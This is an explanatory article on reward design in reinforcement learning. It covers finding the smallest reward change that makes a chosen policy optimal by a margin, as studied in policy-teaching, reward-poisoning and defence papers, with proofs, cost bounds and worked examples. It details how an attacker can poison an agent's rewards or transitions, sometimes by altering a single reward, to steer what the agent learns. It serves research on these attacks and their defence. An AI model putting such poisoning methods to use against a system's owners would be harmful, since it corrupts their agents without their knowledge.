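# Designing rewards that make chosen policies optimal by a margin, for teaching, attack and defence

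## What does it mean to make a policy optimal by a margin?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each action, and looks for the way of acting that collects the most reward over time. The agent can be a robot, a program that plays a game or, in some of the early papers on this subject, a person. Anyone who can change the rewards can change what the agent does. The design problem is to find the smallest change to the rewards that makes a chosen behaviour the agent's best option by a clear margin. Teachers and parents face a version of this problem when they offer incentives. An attacker who tampers with an agent's rewards faces it too, and can use the same mathematics.

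### States, actions and scores

The agent's situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, illustrate this model with a child walking home from school. The map is a four-by-four grid with the school in one corner, home in the opposite corner, a park on the top row and road everywhere else. The squares are the states, and the actions in each state are to walk in one of the compass directions or stay put. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every state and action (here, walking south leads to the square to the south). A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. This child enjoys the park, dislikes the road and gets a reward for arriving home, where the walk ends. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the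 current square and action, not on the route the child took to get there.

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic if it picks at random. With 16 squares and at most five actions, the child has up to 5<sup>16</sup> deterministic policies, about 150 billion. The child's current policy is to head for the park and stay there, but the parents would like a different one.

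Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Zhang and Parkes give the child a discount factor of 0.7, so a treat two steps away is worth 49 per cent of the same treat now.

A smaller world makes the arithmetic easier. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use one with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that always stays collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, multiply this kind of total by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale as a single reward, and call the result the policy's score. Always staying therefore has a score of 1.

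There is a second way to reach the same number. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. Suppose the agent starts in A and follows the policy "move in A, stay in B". It spends one step in A and the rest of time in B. The first step carries a weight of 0.1 and everything after it 0.9, so the pair (A, move) has occupancy 0.1 and the pair (B, stay) has 0.9. Multiply each occupancy by its reward and add: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is the policy's score. In general, with μ for occupancy, *R* for reward and ρ for score,

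$$\rho^{\pi,R}=\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

that is, the score is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward. Nearly everything later rests on this identity. Occupancy depends on the policy and the transition rule, and a designer who alters only rewards leaves both alone. For a fixed policy the score is then a linear function of the rewards, and "this policy beats that one by ε" is a linear inequality in them.

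The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent in Ma and colleagues' world will always stay afterwards, staying in A has a Q-value of 10. Moving has a Q-value of 9, because the agent misses the reward of 1 on that step and collects 1 per step from then on. A policy is optimal from every starting state when its own action has the highest Q-value in each state. A policy's score is 1 − γ times the Q-value of its own first action, averaged over the possible starting states.

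### The design problem

Write R̄ for the original reward, by which the designer judges performance, and *R* for a candidate reward to give the agent instead. Let *W* be the set of policies that the designer wants. The problem is to find the reward nearest to the original under which the best wanted policy beats every unwanted one by at least ε:

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R-\bar R\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\pi\in W}\rho^{\pi,R}\ \ge\ \rho^{\pi',R}+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every unwanted }\pi'.$$

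The designer minimises the design cost, which is the Euclidean length of the change in rewards (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The margin, ε, is measured here in scores. If *W* holds a single policy, that is the target policy. If *W* holds every policy that takes only permitted actions in the states it visits, the designer wants the agent to avoid forbidden actions and accepts any policy that does so. The comparison covers only deterministic policies, because a stochastic policy that takes a bad action rarely enough can score arbitrarily close to the best, and no reward could keep all such policies ε away.

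Without a margin, a designer can require the target policy to be best, which allows ties, or strictly best, which has no minimum-cost solution. Suppose the designer wants the agent in the two-state world always to move. Setting all four rewards to 0.5 changes each by 0.5, at a cost of 1, but makes every policy equally good, so the agent may keep staying. Raising the reward for moving to 0.51 and lowering the reward for staying to 0.49 makes moving strictly best, at a cost of 1.02. Rewards of 0.505 and 0.495 also work, at a cost of 1.01. Shrinking the gap further keeps lowering the cost, but closing it restores the tie. The rewards that make moving strictly best form an open set, and the point of least cost lies on its boundary, outside the set.

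Ma and colleagues introduce their margin for this reason. It requires the target action's Q-value in every state to exceed that of every other action by at least ε. This turns the open set into a closed one, so a lowest-cost reward exists. In the two-state world its cost is 1 + ε, so each unit of margin adds a unit of cost. With ε = 1, Ma and colleagues' solver returned a reward of 0 for staying and 1 for moving, at a cost of 2, and the resulting Q-values were 9 for staying and 10 for moving. They acknowledge that the margin excludes some rewards that would have made the target policy optimal.

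Ties are also dangerous because a tiny change in reward can switch the optimal policy from one action to another. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) traces sudden jumps in trained policies to states where several actions are equally good. Optimal Q-values, however, change continuously with the rewards. By a standard result that Xu restates, if no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal Q-value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The gap between two actions can therefore shrink by at most twice that amount, so a target policy with a Q-value margin of ε stays uniquely optimal if every reward error is smaller than ε(1 − γ)/2. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the policy is safe against errors below 0.05 per reward. This worst-case bound is often pessimistic. In the two-state world, it takes an error of 0.5 to bring back a tie.

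A margin also allows for an agent that optimizes imprecisely. Banihashem and colleagues assume that the agent may choose any deterministic policy whose score is less than ε below the best, and they plan for the worst such choice. If every unwanted policy scores at least ε below the best, the agent cannot choose one.

This protection holds only if the designer and the agent measure ε the same way. Under the reward that Ma and colleagues' solver found, which has a Q-value margin of 1, an agent that starts in A and always moves scores 1. Moving in A and then staying in B scores 0.1. That is only 0.9 lower, so an agent that tolerates any shortfall below 1 might adopt this policy. A Q-value gap measures the loss from one wrong action followed by a return to the target policy, whereas a score gap measures the loss from repeating the wrong action at every visit, weighted by the share of time the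 policy spends in that state, which here is 0.9. The literature uses both measures, so margins from different papers may not be comparable.

### How large is a margin of 1?

Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every score and Q-value by ten. In the designed two-state world, the Q-value margin rises from 1 to 10, but the agent behaves as before. The larger margin has no benefit if the agent's tolerance and the errors in the rewards also grow tenfold.

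A large margin is easy to achieve if the designer can choose rewards of any size. Ma and colleagues prove that their attack problem has a solution for any target policy and any margin ε. They construct one by giving the target action in each state a reward of (1 − γ)ε and every other action a reward of −γε. Doubling ε doubles these rewards.

So a margin is meaningful only relative to something that fixes the scale of the rewards. In the formula above, the design cost does this by tying the new reward to an original one that already has a size. A hard limit on the size of rewards would also work. Zhang and Parkes faced this problem in one of their algorithms, which searches for reward functions with as much slack as possible, slack being their word for the gap. They subtracted a penalty for the size of the rewards to keep the program from choosing large ones just to increase the slack.

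### Teachers, attackers and defenders

The formula applies whether or not the designer means the agent well. The first papers assumed a designer who does, or who at least compensates the agent. Zhang and Parkes called their problem policy teaching. In it, an interested party, whom an economist would call a principal, cannot command the agent or change its preferences but can offer it incentives. These are attached to states and cannot be negative, and the discounted total that the agent can expect to collect is capped. The agent then plans to maximize the sum of its own reward and the incentives. Economists had long studied principals and agents, but mostly in simpler environments where the principal knows the agent's preferences and cannot see its actions. In policy teaching, the principal sees the actions but may have to learn the preferences.

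In the child's case the parents have rewards of their own and look for whichever affordable policy serves them best. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, a workshop paper of the same month, instead fix one desired policy in advance and find the cheapest incentives for it with a linear programme. (The slack in that programme is a gap in the expected value of the next state, so a slack of ε there is a Q-value margin of γε.)

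Both papers also use the margin when the principal does not know the agent's reward. The principal guesses the reward and offers an incentive that would induce the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent does something else, the guess was wrong, and the margin implies that every guess close to it was wrong too. With a Q-value margin of ε, each failed guess rules out a cube of reward functions with side ε(1 − γ)/γ, which proves that the search must end. In the child experiments, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, so the side of the cube is about 0.004, against rewards of around 1 or 2, and the proof alone gives only a very weak bound on the number of rounds. The search was much faster in practice, and the best rule for choosing guesses needed fewer than seven rounds on average at every problem size tried. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives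 conditions under which the search converges logarithmically, and extends the method to target policies that specify only part of the agent's behaviour.

Security researchers took up the problem in 2019. Ma and colleagues studied a victim that learns from a fixed batch of recorded experience, in which the attacker can change only the rewards. This is reward poisoning, which means changing an agent's rewards during training, against its owner's interest, so that it learns the attacker's target policy. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) lists the policy-teaching papers among earlier work on manipulating rewards, and keeps "teaching" in its title although its designer is an adversary. It states the margin in scores, for agents that maximise average reward. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning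 Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), adds discounted reward and notes that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher. The attacker knows the original rewards and transitions, but not the agent's learning algorithm. Two years later, Banihashem and colleagues replaced the attacker with a designer who wants to keep an agent away from actions that may be unsafe.

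What counts as a small change depends on the role. An attacker wants a change with a small Euclidean length because it is harder to notice. The attacker can raise some rewards and lower others, and the length counts every altered reward, even in places the agent will never go. A principal of the 2008 kind can only add to rewards, and pays only for what the agent collects. In the two-state world, a designer who may not lower the reward for staying has to add 2 to the reward for moving to get the agent to move with the same Q-value margin of 1. That change has a Euclidean length of about 2.8, compared with 2 for the attacker's, and a principal would pay 2 at every step the agent moved.

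The remaining role is the agent that suspects tampering. It sees only the designed reward but wants to do well under the original one. If the target policy was not already ahead by ε, an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible stops once it is, so at least one gap between the target policy and an alternative is exactly ε. In the two-state world, both gaps are. An agent that knows how such attacks work can treat a gap of exactly ε as evidence about the original rewards.

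### The contrast with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that an agent could be maximising, given its policy. The inequalities are almost the same as in reward design, and Zhang and Parkes took theirs from inverse reinforcement learning. But in inverse reinforcement learning the policy is data and the reward is an unknown fact about the agent, whereas a reward designer starts with a policy as a goal and chooses the reward.

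Too many rewards fit the behaviour an observer sees. The extreme case, given in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. A designer who requires a positive margin rules this reward out, since all policies tie under it. The designer must also get the scale of the reward right. When the aim is to have a machine imitate an expert, any non-degenerate reward that yields the right policy will do, because the engineer can install it directly in the machine. An incentive, however, is added to what the agent already wants, so it must be large enough to change what the agent does. In Zhang and Parkes's example of a customer buying a car, a five-dollar discount may point in the right direction but will not change the purchase. A principal who has learned only the shape of the customer's preferences, and not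 their size, could easily make that offer.

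## How is the cheapest reward for one target policy found?

A designer who wants one particular policy has a simpler problem than one who would accept any of several. Write π<sub>†</sub> for the target policy, which is deterministic. The designer solves

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R-\bar R\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^{\pi_\dagger,R}\ \ge\ \rho^{\pi,R}+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every deterministic }\pi\neq\pi_\dagger,$$

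with the margin ε measured in scores. Mathematicians call an optimisation problem of this form a programme. Rakhsha and colleagues study it for a planning agent, which receives a full description of the states, transitions and rewards and works out its best policy before it acts. The designer, who is an attacker in their papers, knows the original description and edits the rewards before the agent receives them. (An agent that learns by trial and error is a different matter, because the attacker may then have to pay at every step.)

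The programme as written has far too many constraints to solve. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|<sup>|S|</sup> deterministic policies, and every one except the target adds a constraint. The child's sixteen-square map could give 150 billion constraints. A chain of 100 states with two actions in each gives 2<sup>100</sup> − 1, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which is more than any computer could list.

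### Why it is enough to check the neighbours

A neighbour policy differs from the target policy in exactly one state. Each state has |A| − 1 unwanted actions, so there are |S| × (|A| − 1) neighbours, which is at most 64 for the child and 100 for the chain. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by ε if and only if it beats every neighbour by ε, so the designer can drop the constraints for all other policies.

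Comparing the target policy with its neighbours is enough to detect a gain from deviating in two states. Suppose an agent would lose by taking only the first turn of a detour but gain by taking both turns. Then an agent already at the second junction must gain by taking the second turn. The policy that takes only the second turn is a neighbour, and it would beat the target policy as long as the agent sometimes reaches that junction.

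To guarantee that a solution exists, Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the environment is ergodic, which here means that every policy spends a positive share of its time in every state. Without this assumption, there may be no solution. Suppose the agent in the two-state world starts in A and the target policy is always to stay. The neighbour that stays in A and moves in B never reaches B, so it always has the same score as the target policy, and no reward can put a gap of ε between them.

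The proof uses an identity from earlier work. For any two policies π and π′,

$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi'}=\sum_{s}\mu^{\pi'}(s)\,\bigl[\,Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\,\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the loss from taking the action of π′ once in state *s* and following π from then on. The difference in score between π and π′ is the sum of these losses over all states, each weighted by the share of time that π′ spends in that state.

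Suppose now that the target policy beats every neighbour by at least ε. Write ν for the neighbour that takes action *a* in state *s* and otherwise follows the target. The two policies agree everywhere else, so only one term of the sum survives:

$$\rho^{\pi_\dagger}-\rho^{\nu}=\mu^{\nu}(s)\,\bigl[\,Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The left side is positive, and so is the share of time, by ergodicity. The bracket must therefore be positive too. This holds for every state and every unwanted action, so the target action always has the highest Q-value. Now compare the target with any other policy at all. No term in the identity is negative and at least one is positive, so the target policy is the only optimal one. (In the printed proof the two Q-values in the last line of this step are the wrong way round, but the argument is sound.)

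That puts every other policy behind the target, though not yet by ε. Take a policy π<sub>*k*</sub> that differs from the target in *k* states, where *k* is more than one, and use the identity again with the roles exchanged:

$$0<\rho^{\pi_\dagger}-\rho^{\pi_k}=\sum_{s}\mu^{\pi_\dagger}(s)\,\bigl[\,Q^{\pi_k}(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-Q^{\pi_k}(s,\pi_k(s))\,\bigr].$$

A sum can be positive only if one of its terms is, so in some state the target action improves on the action of π<sub>*k*</sub>. Switching only that state back to the target action gives a policy that differs from the target in *k* − 1 states and, by the identity, has a higher score. Repeating this until one difference is left gives a neighbour, which scores at least ε below the target. The score never falls during these steps, so the starting policy must also score at least ε below the target.

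The order of the switches matters because switching back the wrong state first can lower the score. The proof shows only that the designer can safely switch back at least one state at every stage.

### A convex problem

Changing the rewards does not change any occupancy, so each remaining constraint is linear in the rewards, with weights the designer can compute in advance.

Each linear constraint divides the space of reward functions along a flat surface and allows only those on one side. The reward functions that satisfy every constraint form a convex region, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable reward functions is also acceptable. The designer wants the point in this region closest to the original reward. A search for it cannot get stuck at a point that is only better than those nearby, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

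For Euclidean distance there is also only one solution. If two acceptable rewards were equally close to the original, the point halfway between them would be acceptable and closer still. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models the attacker as choosing this solution, so in an ergodic environment the original reward, the target policy and the margin together uniquely determine the poisoned reward. Rakhsha and colleagues also allow other distance measures, such as the sum of the changes or the largest single change. These keep the problem convex but can leave several solutions equally close to the original.

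All of this depends on having a single target policy. When several policies are acceptable, the allowed rewards are the union of one convex region per policy, and that union is usually not convex. This is part of why Banihashem and colleagues find the problem with many acceptable policies computationally hard.

### The same problem in Q-values

Ma and colleagues derive a similar programme for a victim that learns from a batch of records, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The victim estimates the transition probabilities by counting and the rewards by averaging, then computes the best policy for those estimates. Every state-action pair must appear in the batch at least once so that the victim has rewards to average. The attacker knows the batch and the estimation method.

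With *R̂* and *P̂* for the victim's estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities, and *V*(*x*) for the Q-value of the target action in state *x*, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the records that satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\hat R_{sa}+\gamma\sum_{x}\hat P_{sa}(x)\,V(x),\qquad V(s)\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon,$$

where *x* runs over the possible next states. The equation covers every state-action pair and the inequality every unwanted action. Normally the equation for optimal Q-values contains a maximum over the next action, which is not linear. Here the inequality already guarantees that the target action is the best one, so Ma and colleagues can write it in place of the maximum. Everything is then linear. There is one inequality for each unwanted action in each state, exactly as many as there are neighbours, and no separate reduction is necessary because a Q-value already describes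 a single departure from the target policy.

If the batch holds several records of the same state-action pair, at least one of the smallest possible attacks shifts all their rewards by the same amount. The victim uses only the pair's average reward, and an uneven change that moves the average equally is at least as large. The attacker can therefore choose one adjustment per pair, as in the programme for the planning agent.

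By the one-term identity from the proof, the score gap between the target and a neighbour equals the Q-value gap in the state where their actions differ, multiplied by the share of time the neighbour spends there. A score margin of ε therefore requires a Q-value gap of ε divided by that share.

For agents that maximise average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues express the share as one divided by the average number of steps the neighbour takes to return to the changed state. If the return takes 20 steps on average, the Q-value gap must be 20ε. The average return time is never more than 1 + *D*, where *D* is the largest expected number of steps between any two states under the target policy, so a Q-value gap of ε(1 + *D*) everywhere is enough.

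A score margin therefore requires large changes to the reward in states the agent seldom visits. A mistake there hardly affects the total score, so the designer has to penalize it heavily to lower the total by ε. A Q-value margin requires the same gap in every state. Because it compares actions even in states the agent would not reach, it also works for target policies that never visit some states. It is still possible in the case above where no reward could create a score margin.

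### The two-state example in full

Ma and colleagues used a solver to find the attack that changes the rewards least in the two-state world, but it can also be calculated by hand. The original reward is 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The target policy is to always move, and in each state the Q-value of moving must be at least 1 higher than that of staying. The batch contains four records, one for each state-action pair.

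The two states are interchangeable, so swapping the rewards of A and B in the cheapest solution gives an equally cheap one. Because the cheapest solution is unique, both states must have the same reward *m* for moving and the same reward *s* for staying. An agent that always moves collects *m* at every step, so moving has a Q-value of *m*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*m*. Staying once and then moving forever has a Q-value of *s* + 0.9 × 10*m* = *s* + 9*m*. The gap between the two Q-values is *m* − *s*, which must be at least 1.

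Initially, *m* is 0 and *s* is 1. Raising *m* by *x* and lowering *s* by *y* makes the gap *x* + *y* − 1. The gap must be at least 1, so *x* + *y* must be at least 2. There are two rewards of each kind, so the distance between the original and new rewards is the square root of 2*x*² + 2*y*². This is smallest when *x* and *y* are both 1. The reward is then 0 for staying and 1 for moving, and the distance is √4 = 2.

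This matches the poisoned batch in the paper. Ma and colleagues also ran value iteration on that batch, as the victim would, updating the Q-values repeatedly until they stopped changing. The final Q-values had a gap of exactly 1, which is on the edge of the permitted region.

For an agent that starts in A, the identity also gives the score margins. The neighbour that stays in A spends all its time in the changed state, so its score gap is 1 × 1 = 1. The neighbour that moves in A and stays in B spends 0.9 of its time in B, so its gap is 0.9, as found earlier.

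The only other policy is always to stay, which scores 0. Switching A back to the target action raises its score to 0.1 and turns it into a neighbour, as in the proof. (Starting only in A, this world is not ergodic, but for this target the argument goes through.)

To get a margin of 1 in scores, the designer needs a Q-value gap of 1 in A and 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in B, so the two states are no longer symmetric. The cheapest rewards are about 1.02 for moving in A, 1.03 for moving in B, 0.03 for staying in A and −0.08 for staying in B, at a cost of 2.06. Most of the extra change is in the reward for staying in B.

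Ma and colleagues compare their attack with reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Shaping gives each state a number called its potential. It then adds the next state's discounted potential to every reward and subtracts the current state's potential. With a potential of 10 in both states, the reward for staying becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 and the reward for moving becomes 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. The victim still stays, and value iteration settles after one round. Yet shaping has changed each of the four rewards by 1, which is exactly as large a change as the attack in Euclidean length, so a defender who looks only at the size of a change could not tell the two apart.

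### What the change costs

Ma and colleagues' attack always has a solution because, for given transitions, reward functions and tables of optimal Q-values correspond one to one. Subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state from each entry in a table recovers the rewards. An attacker can therefore choose any table in which each target action's Q-value exceeds those of the alternatives by ε, then compute the rewards that produce it.

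The cost depends on how far behind the target policy is at the start. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best unwanted action's original Q-value exceeds that of the target action, plus ε (or zero if the margin is already there). If the batch has *T* records, and the rarest state-action pair appears *n* times, Ma and colleagues show that the Euclidean cost of the best attack satisfies

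$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,\sqrt{n}\ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,\sqrt{T}.$$

In the two-state world, Δ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, *n* is 1 and *T* is 4. The lower bound is ½ × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.1 and the upper bound is ½ × 1.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.8. The actual cost, 2, lies between them.

The upper bound comes from an attack that raises the Q-value of every target action by Δ/2, lowers all the others by Δ/2, and recovers the rewards from the new Q-values. This changes each reward by at most (1 + γ)Δ/2. In the two-state world, the Q-value of moving rises from 9 to 10 and that of staying falls from 10 to 9. The recovered rewards are 1 for moving and 0 for staying, which is the cheapest solution. The bound is 3.8 because it allows each reward to change by 1.9, but each changes by only 1.

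The lower bound holds because some Q-value must change by at least Δ/2. If each reward changes by at most δ, no Q-value can change by more than δ/(1 − γ), so at least one reward must change by at least (1 − γ)Δ/2.

An attacker can compute both bounds from the clean batch without solving the programme, but they are only a rough guide to the cost. The factors (1 + γ) and (1 − γ) alone put the bounds 19 times apart when γ = 0.9 and 199 times apart when γ = 0.99. The bounds are more informative about how the cost grows. It rises in proportion to Δ and, when the batch grows evenly, to the square root of the number of records. If the two-state batch held 100 copies of each record, the attacker would have to change 400 rewards by 1 each, at a cost of 20.

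Rakhsha and colleagues prove similar bounds for a planning agent that maximises average reward. For each unwanted action *a* in state *s*, with ν again the neighbour that takes it, they define

$$\chi_\varepsilon(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho^{\nu}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}+\varepsilon}{\mu^{\nu}(s)}\right\},$$

using the original rewards. This is the amount by which the Q-value of *a* has to fall relative to the target action. The programme always has a solution, and its cost is at most the length of the list of all these amounts. The designer can achieve that by leaving the rewards of the target actions alone and lowering the reward of each unwanted action by its own χ.

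This is seldom the cheapest way. In the two-state world with a Q-value margin of 1, it would lower the reward for staying from 1 to −1 in both states, at a cost of 2.8. Splitting the change between the rewards for staying and moving reduces the cost to 2.

The lower bound is α/2 times the largest χ, where α is the smallest probability that the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs share. With no discount factor, only this overlap limits how far a change in one reward can spread through the Q-values, as discounting does in Ma and colleagues' bound. If two actions lead with certainty to different states, α is zero, so the lower bound is zero and rules out nothing.

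### One altered reward in a maze

In one of Ma and colleagues' larger experiments, an agent has to walk to a goal in a grid world. Ordinary squares give a reward of −1, grey squares give −10, and reaching the goal gives 2, after which the agent stays there and receives no further reward. The best policy takes a long way round the grey squares. The attacker wants the agent to take a shorter path through two of them, with a Q-value margin of 0.1. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this has a Euclidean length of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the list of original rewards. It raises rewards along the wanted path and lowers them along the old one, with larger changes near the start, where they have more effect.

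When the attacker minimises the sum of the changes instead, the solution alters only one reward. It adds 3.27 to the reward for "go up" in the goal square, which is the target policy's action there. An agent that reaches the goal can then collect this reward at every step forever. It collects more if it arrives sooner, so its best route is through the grey squares, despite the two penalties. The sum includes the change to this reward only once, however often the agent collects it.

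A second grid world has two goals, and the attacker steers the agent to the farther one. The change to the rewards has a Euclidean length of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. Minimising the sum of the changes instead gives a total of 1.05 and alters the rewards of 12 out of 124 state-action pairs.

Ma and colleagues present these costs as small compared with the original rewards. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because adding 100 to every reward, including those at the goal, would make the cost of the attack look tiny without changing the cost itself or any comparison between policies. Counting the altered rewards avoids this problem, and by that measure the attack that changes one reward is striking.

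### When the designer cannot choose every reward freely

Every policy is a possible target in these examples because the designer can set the reward of each state-action pair separately. This is not true of linear-quadratic control, a standard model in engineering. States and actions there are lists of real numbers. For a vehicle, the state might be its position and velocity, and the action the force on it. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. The agent has a loss instead of a reward, equal to a quadratic function of the state plus a quadratic penalty on the action. The best policy is always linear and sets the action in state *s* to *Ks* + *k*, where *K* is a matrix and *k* a fixed offset.

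Nonlinear target policies therefore cannot be achieved. Many linear policies cannot be achieved either, because the loss cannot keep falling as the agent moves farther from some point, and using force must always add to the loss. Ma and colleagues show that a linear policy is a possible target only if it is the best policy for some loss of this kind.

For example, suppose that in one dimension the next position is the current position plus the agent's push. By the formula for the best policy, *K* is then between −1 and 0 for every permitted loss. The policy with *K* = 0.5, which pushes an object farther away the farther it has already gone, is linear, but no permitted loss makes it optimal.

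The attack is harder to compute as well. The victim fits a loss to its data under the two restrictions just described, so the attacker has one optimisation problem inside another. Ma and colleagues move the restrictions from the inner problem to the outer one. This makes the whole thing convex, though it may miss the cheapest attack. To be sure that a solution exists, they assume that the attacker obtains the target policy by solving a control problem with a loss of its own. They do not use a margin here, and could not have one of the earlier kind, because a push that differs very slightly from the best one is almost as good. (The symbol ε appears in this part of their paper with another meaning, the minimum cost of using force.)

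The method was tested on a simulated vehicle whose original loss sends it to the point (0, 0). By changing the rewards in 400 recorded steps, the attack made the victim learn a policy that takes the vehicle close to (0, 1) instead. The changes had a Euclidean norm of 0.73, against 112.94 for the original rewards. A version that minimised the total size of the changes altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. The learned policy matched the target to the precision printed in the paper. Almost all the difference from the original policy was in the offset *k*, which sets where the vehicle comes to rest, and the matrix *K* hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can move the destination with small changes to the rewards, but it does not test a target policy that steers differently.

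*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies another restricted case, linear rewards, and uses a convex programme to find the largest margin an attacker can achieve.

### Changing the transitions as well

An attacker can sometimes influence the state that follows an action more easily than the reward for it. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of inventory management, where supply and demand determine the next state. Their conference paper covers attackers who change either the rewards or the transitions, and their extended version adds attackers who change both.

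Changing only the transitions may not put the target policy far enough ahead. If every state and action gives the same reward, all policies have the same score whatever the transitions are. If the rewards differ, but by no more than ε, changing the transitions may put the target policy ahead, but not by the required margin. The problem is also no longer convex, because occupancy changes with the transitions instead of being a known weight. Rakhsha and colleagues keep the environment ergodic by not letting the attacker reduce any transition probability below a fixed fraction δ of its original value.

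For joint attacks, they set a cost of *C<sub>r</sub>* for each unit of change in a reward and *C<sub>p</sub>* for each unit of change in a transition probability. Suppose the attacker moves some probability from a valuable next state to the least valuable one. Each unit moved lowers the action's Q-value by γ times the difference in value between the two states. It costs 2*C<sub>p</sub>*, because the probability removed and the probability added both count. Lowering the Q-value by the same amount through the reward would cost γ*C<sub>r</sub>* times the difference in value, so moving probability costs less whenever that amount is more than 2*C<sub>p</sub>*.

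Their upper bound on the cost comes from an attack that follows this rule. For each unwanted action, it redirects probability away from the most valuable next states while that is the cheaper option, then lowers the reward to close whatever gap is left. The lower bound is

$$\text{cost}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta\alpha}{2/C_r+\gamma H/C_p}\ \max_{s,a}\chi_0(s,a),$$

where *H* is the difference in value between the best and worst states under the target policy in the original environment. The bound falls when either kind of change is cheap, and when *H* is large, because redirecting the agent then does more damage. It uses χ with a margin of zero. If the target policy is already the best one, but by less than ε, the lower bound is zero even though the attacker still has to pay something.

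Rakhsha and colleagues tried the attacks on a chain of four states. The agent can go left or right, and each action succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the next state is random. The reward is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in a third, whatever the agent does, and the fourth state's reward varied from −5 to 5 across the experiments. The target policy was always to go right, with score margins from 0 to 1. Here α is 0.1, so the average-reward bounds on the largest change to any single reward differ by a factor of 20.

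Changing only the rewards worked at every margin, but the cost rose with the margin. Changing only the transitions was impossible above a margin of 0.85 for an agent that maximised average reward, and above 0.75 in the extended version, where the agent had a discount factor of 0.99. Changing both together often cost much less than changing either alone. The pattern was the same in a nine-state navigation task.

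Part of that result was certain in advance, because an attacker who can change both rewards and transitions can choose to change only one. The best joint attack therefore never needs a larger weighted change than the best attack of a single kind. How much smaller the change is depends on the weights, which were 3 for rewards and 1 for transitions. The total change in one action's transition probabilities can never exceed 2, so redirecting an action completely added at most 2 to the weighted change, while changing its reward by 1 added 3. A higher weight on transitions would shrink the advantage.

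Rakhsha and colleagues also timed the solvers on longer chains. The last column shows joint attacks that do not change the rewards or transitions of the target actions. This restriction makes the problem convex again.

| States in the chain | Rewards only | Transitions only | Both | Both, target actions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 s | 3.09 s | 8.35 s | 0.06 s |
| 20 | 0.04 s | 14.98 s | 42.45 s | 0.22 s |
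| 100 | 0.61 s | 126.97 s | 273.20 s | 1.27 s |

The slow columns are for the non-convex problems. For these, the solver starts from a pool of altered environments, solves the convex version for each one and keeps the best result, so it may miss the optimal attack. When the attack changes only rewards, the solver finds the exact optimum for the 100-state chain in 0.61 seconds, using 100 constraints instead of 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

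## Which policies and sets of policies can a reward single out at all?

Suppose the designer can give every state-action pair any reward, with no penalty for changing it. Ma and colleagues' construction can then make any single deterministic policy optimal. But a designer may also have requirements about several policies at once, and sometimes no reward meets them.

### Policies as points

A policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Not every point is possible. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, give the conditions. No entry may be negative, and the share of time spent in each state has to match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere:

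$$\sum_a \mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

Here *d*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) is the probability of starting in *s*, and *P* gives the transition probabilities. (Wu and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, which only changes the scale.)

These conditions are linear, so the possible points fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides, such as a cube. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this polytope has at most |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions and that every point in it is a weighted average of its corners, which are the points for deterministic policies.

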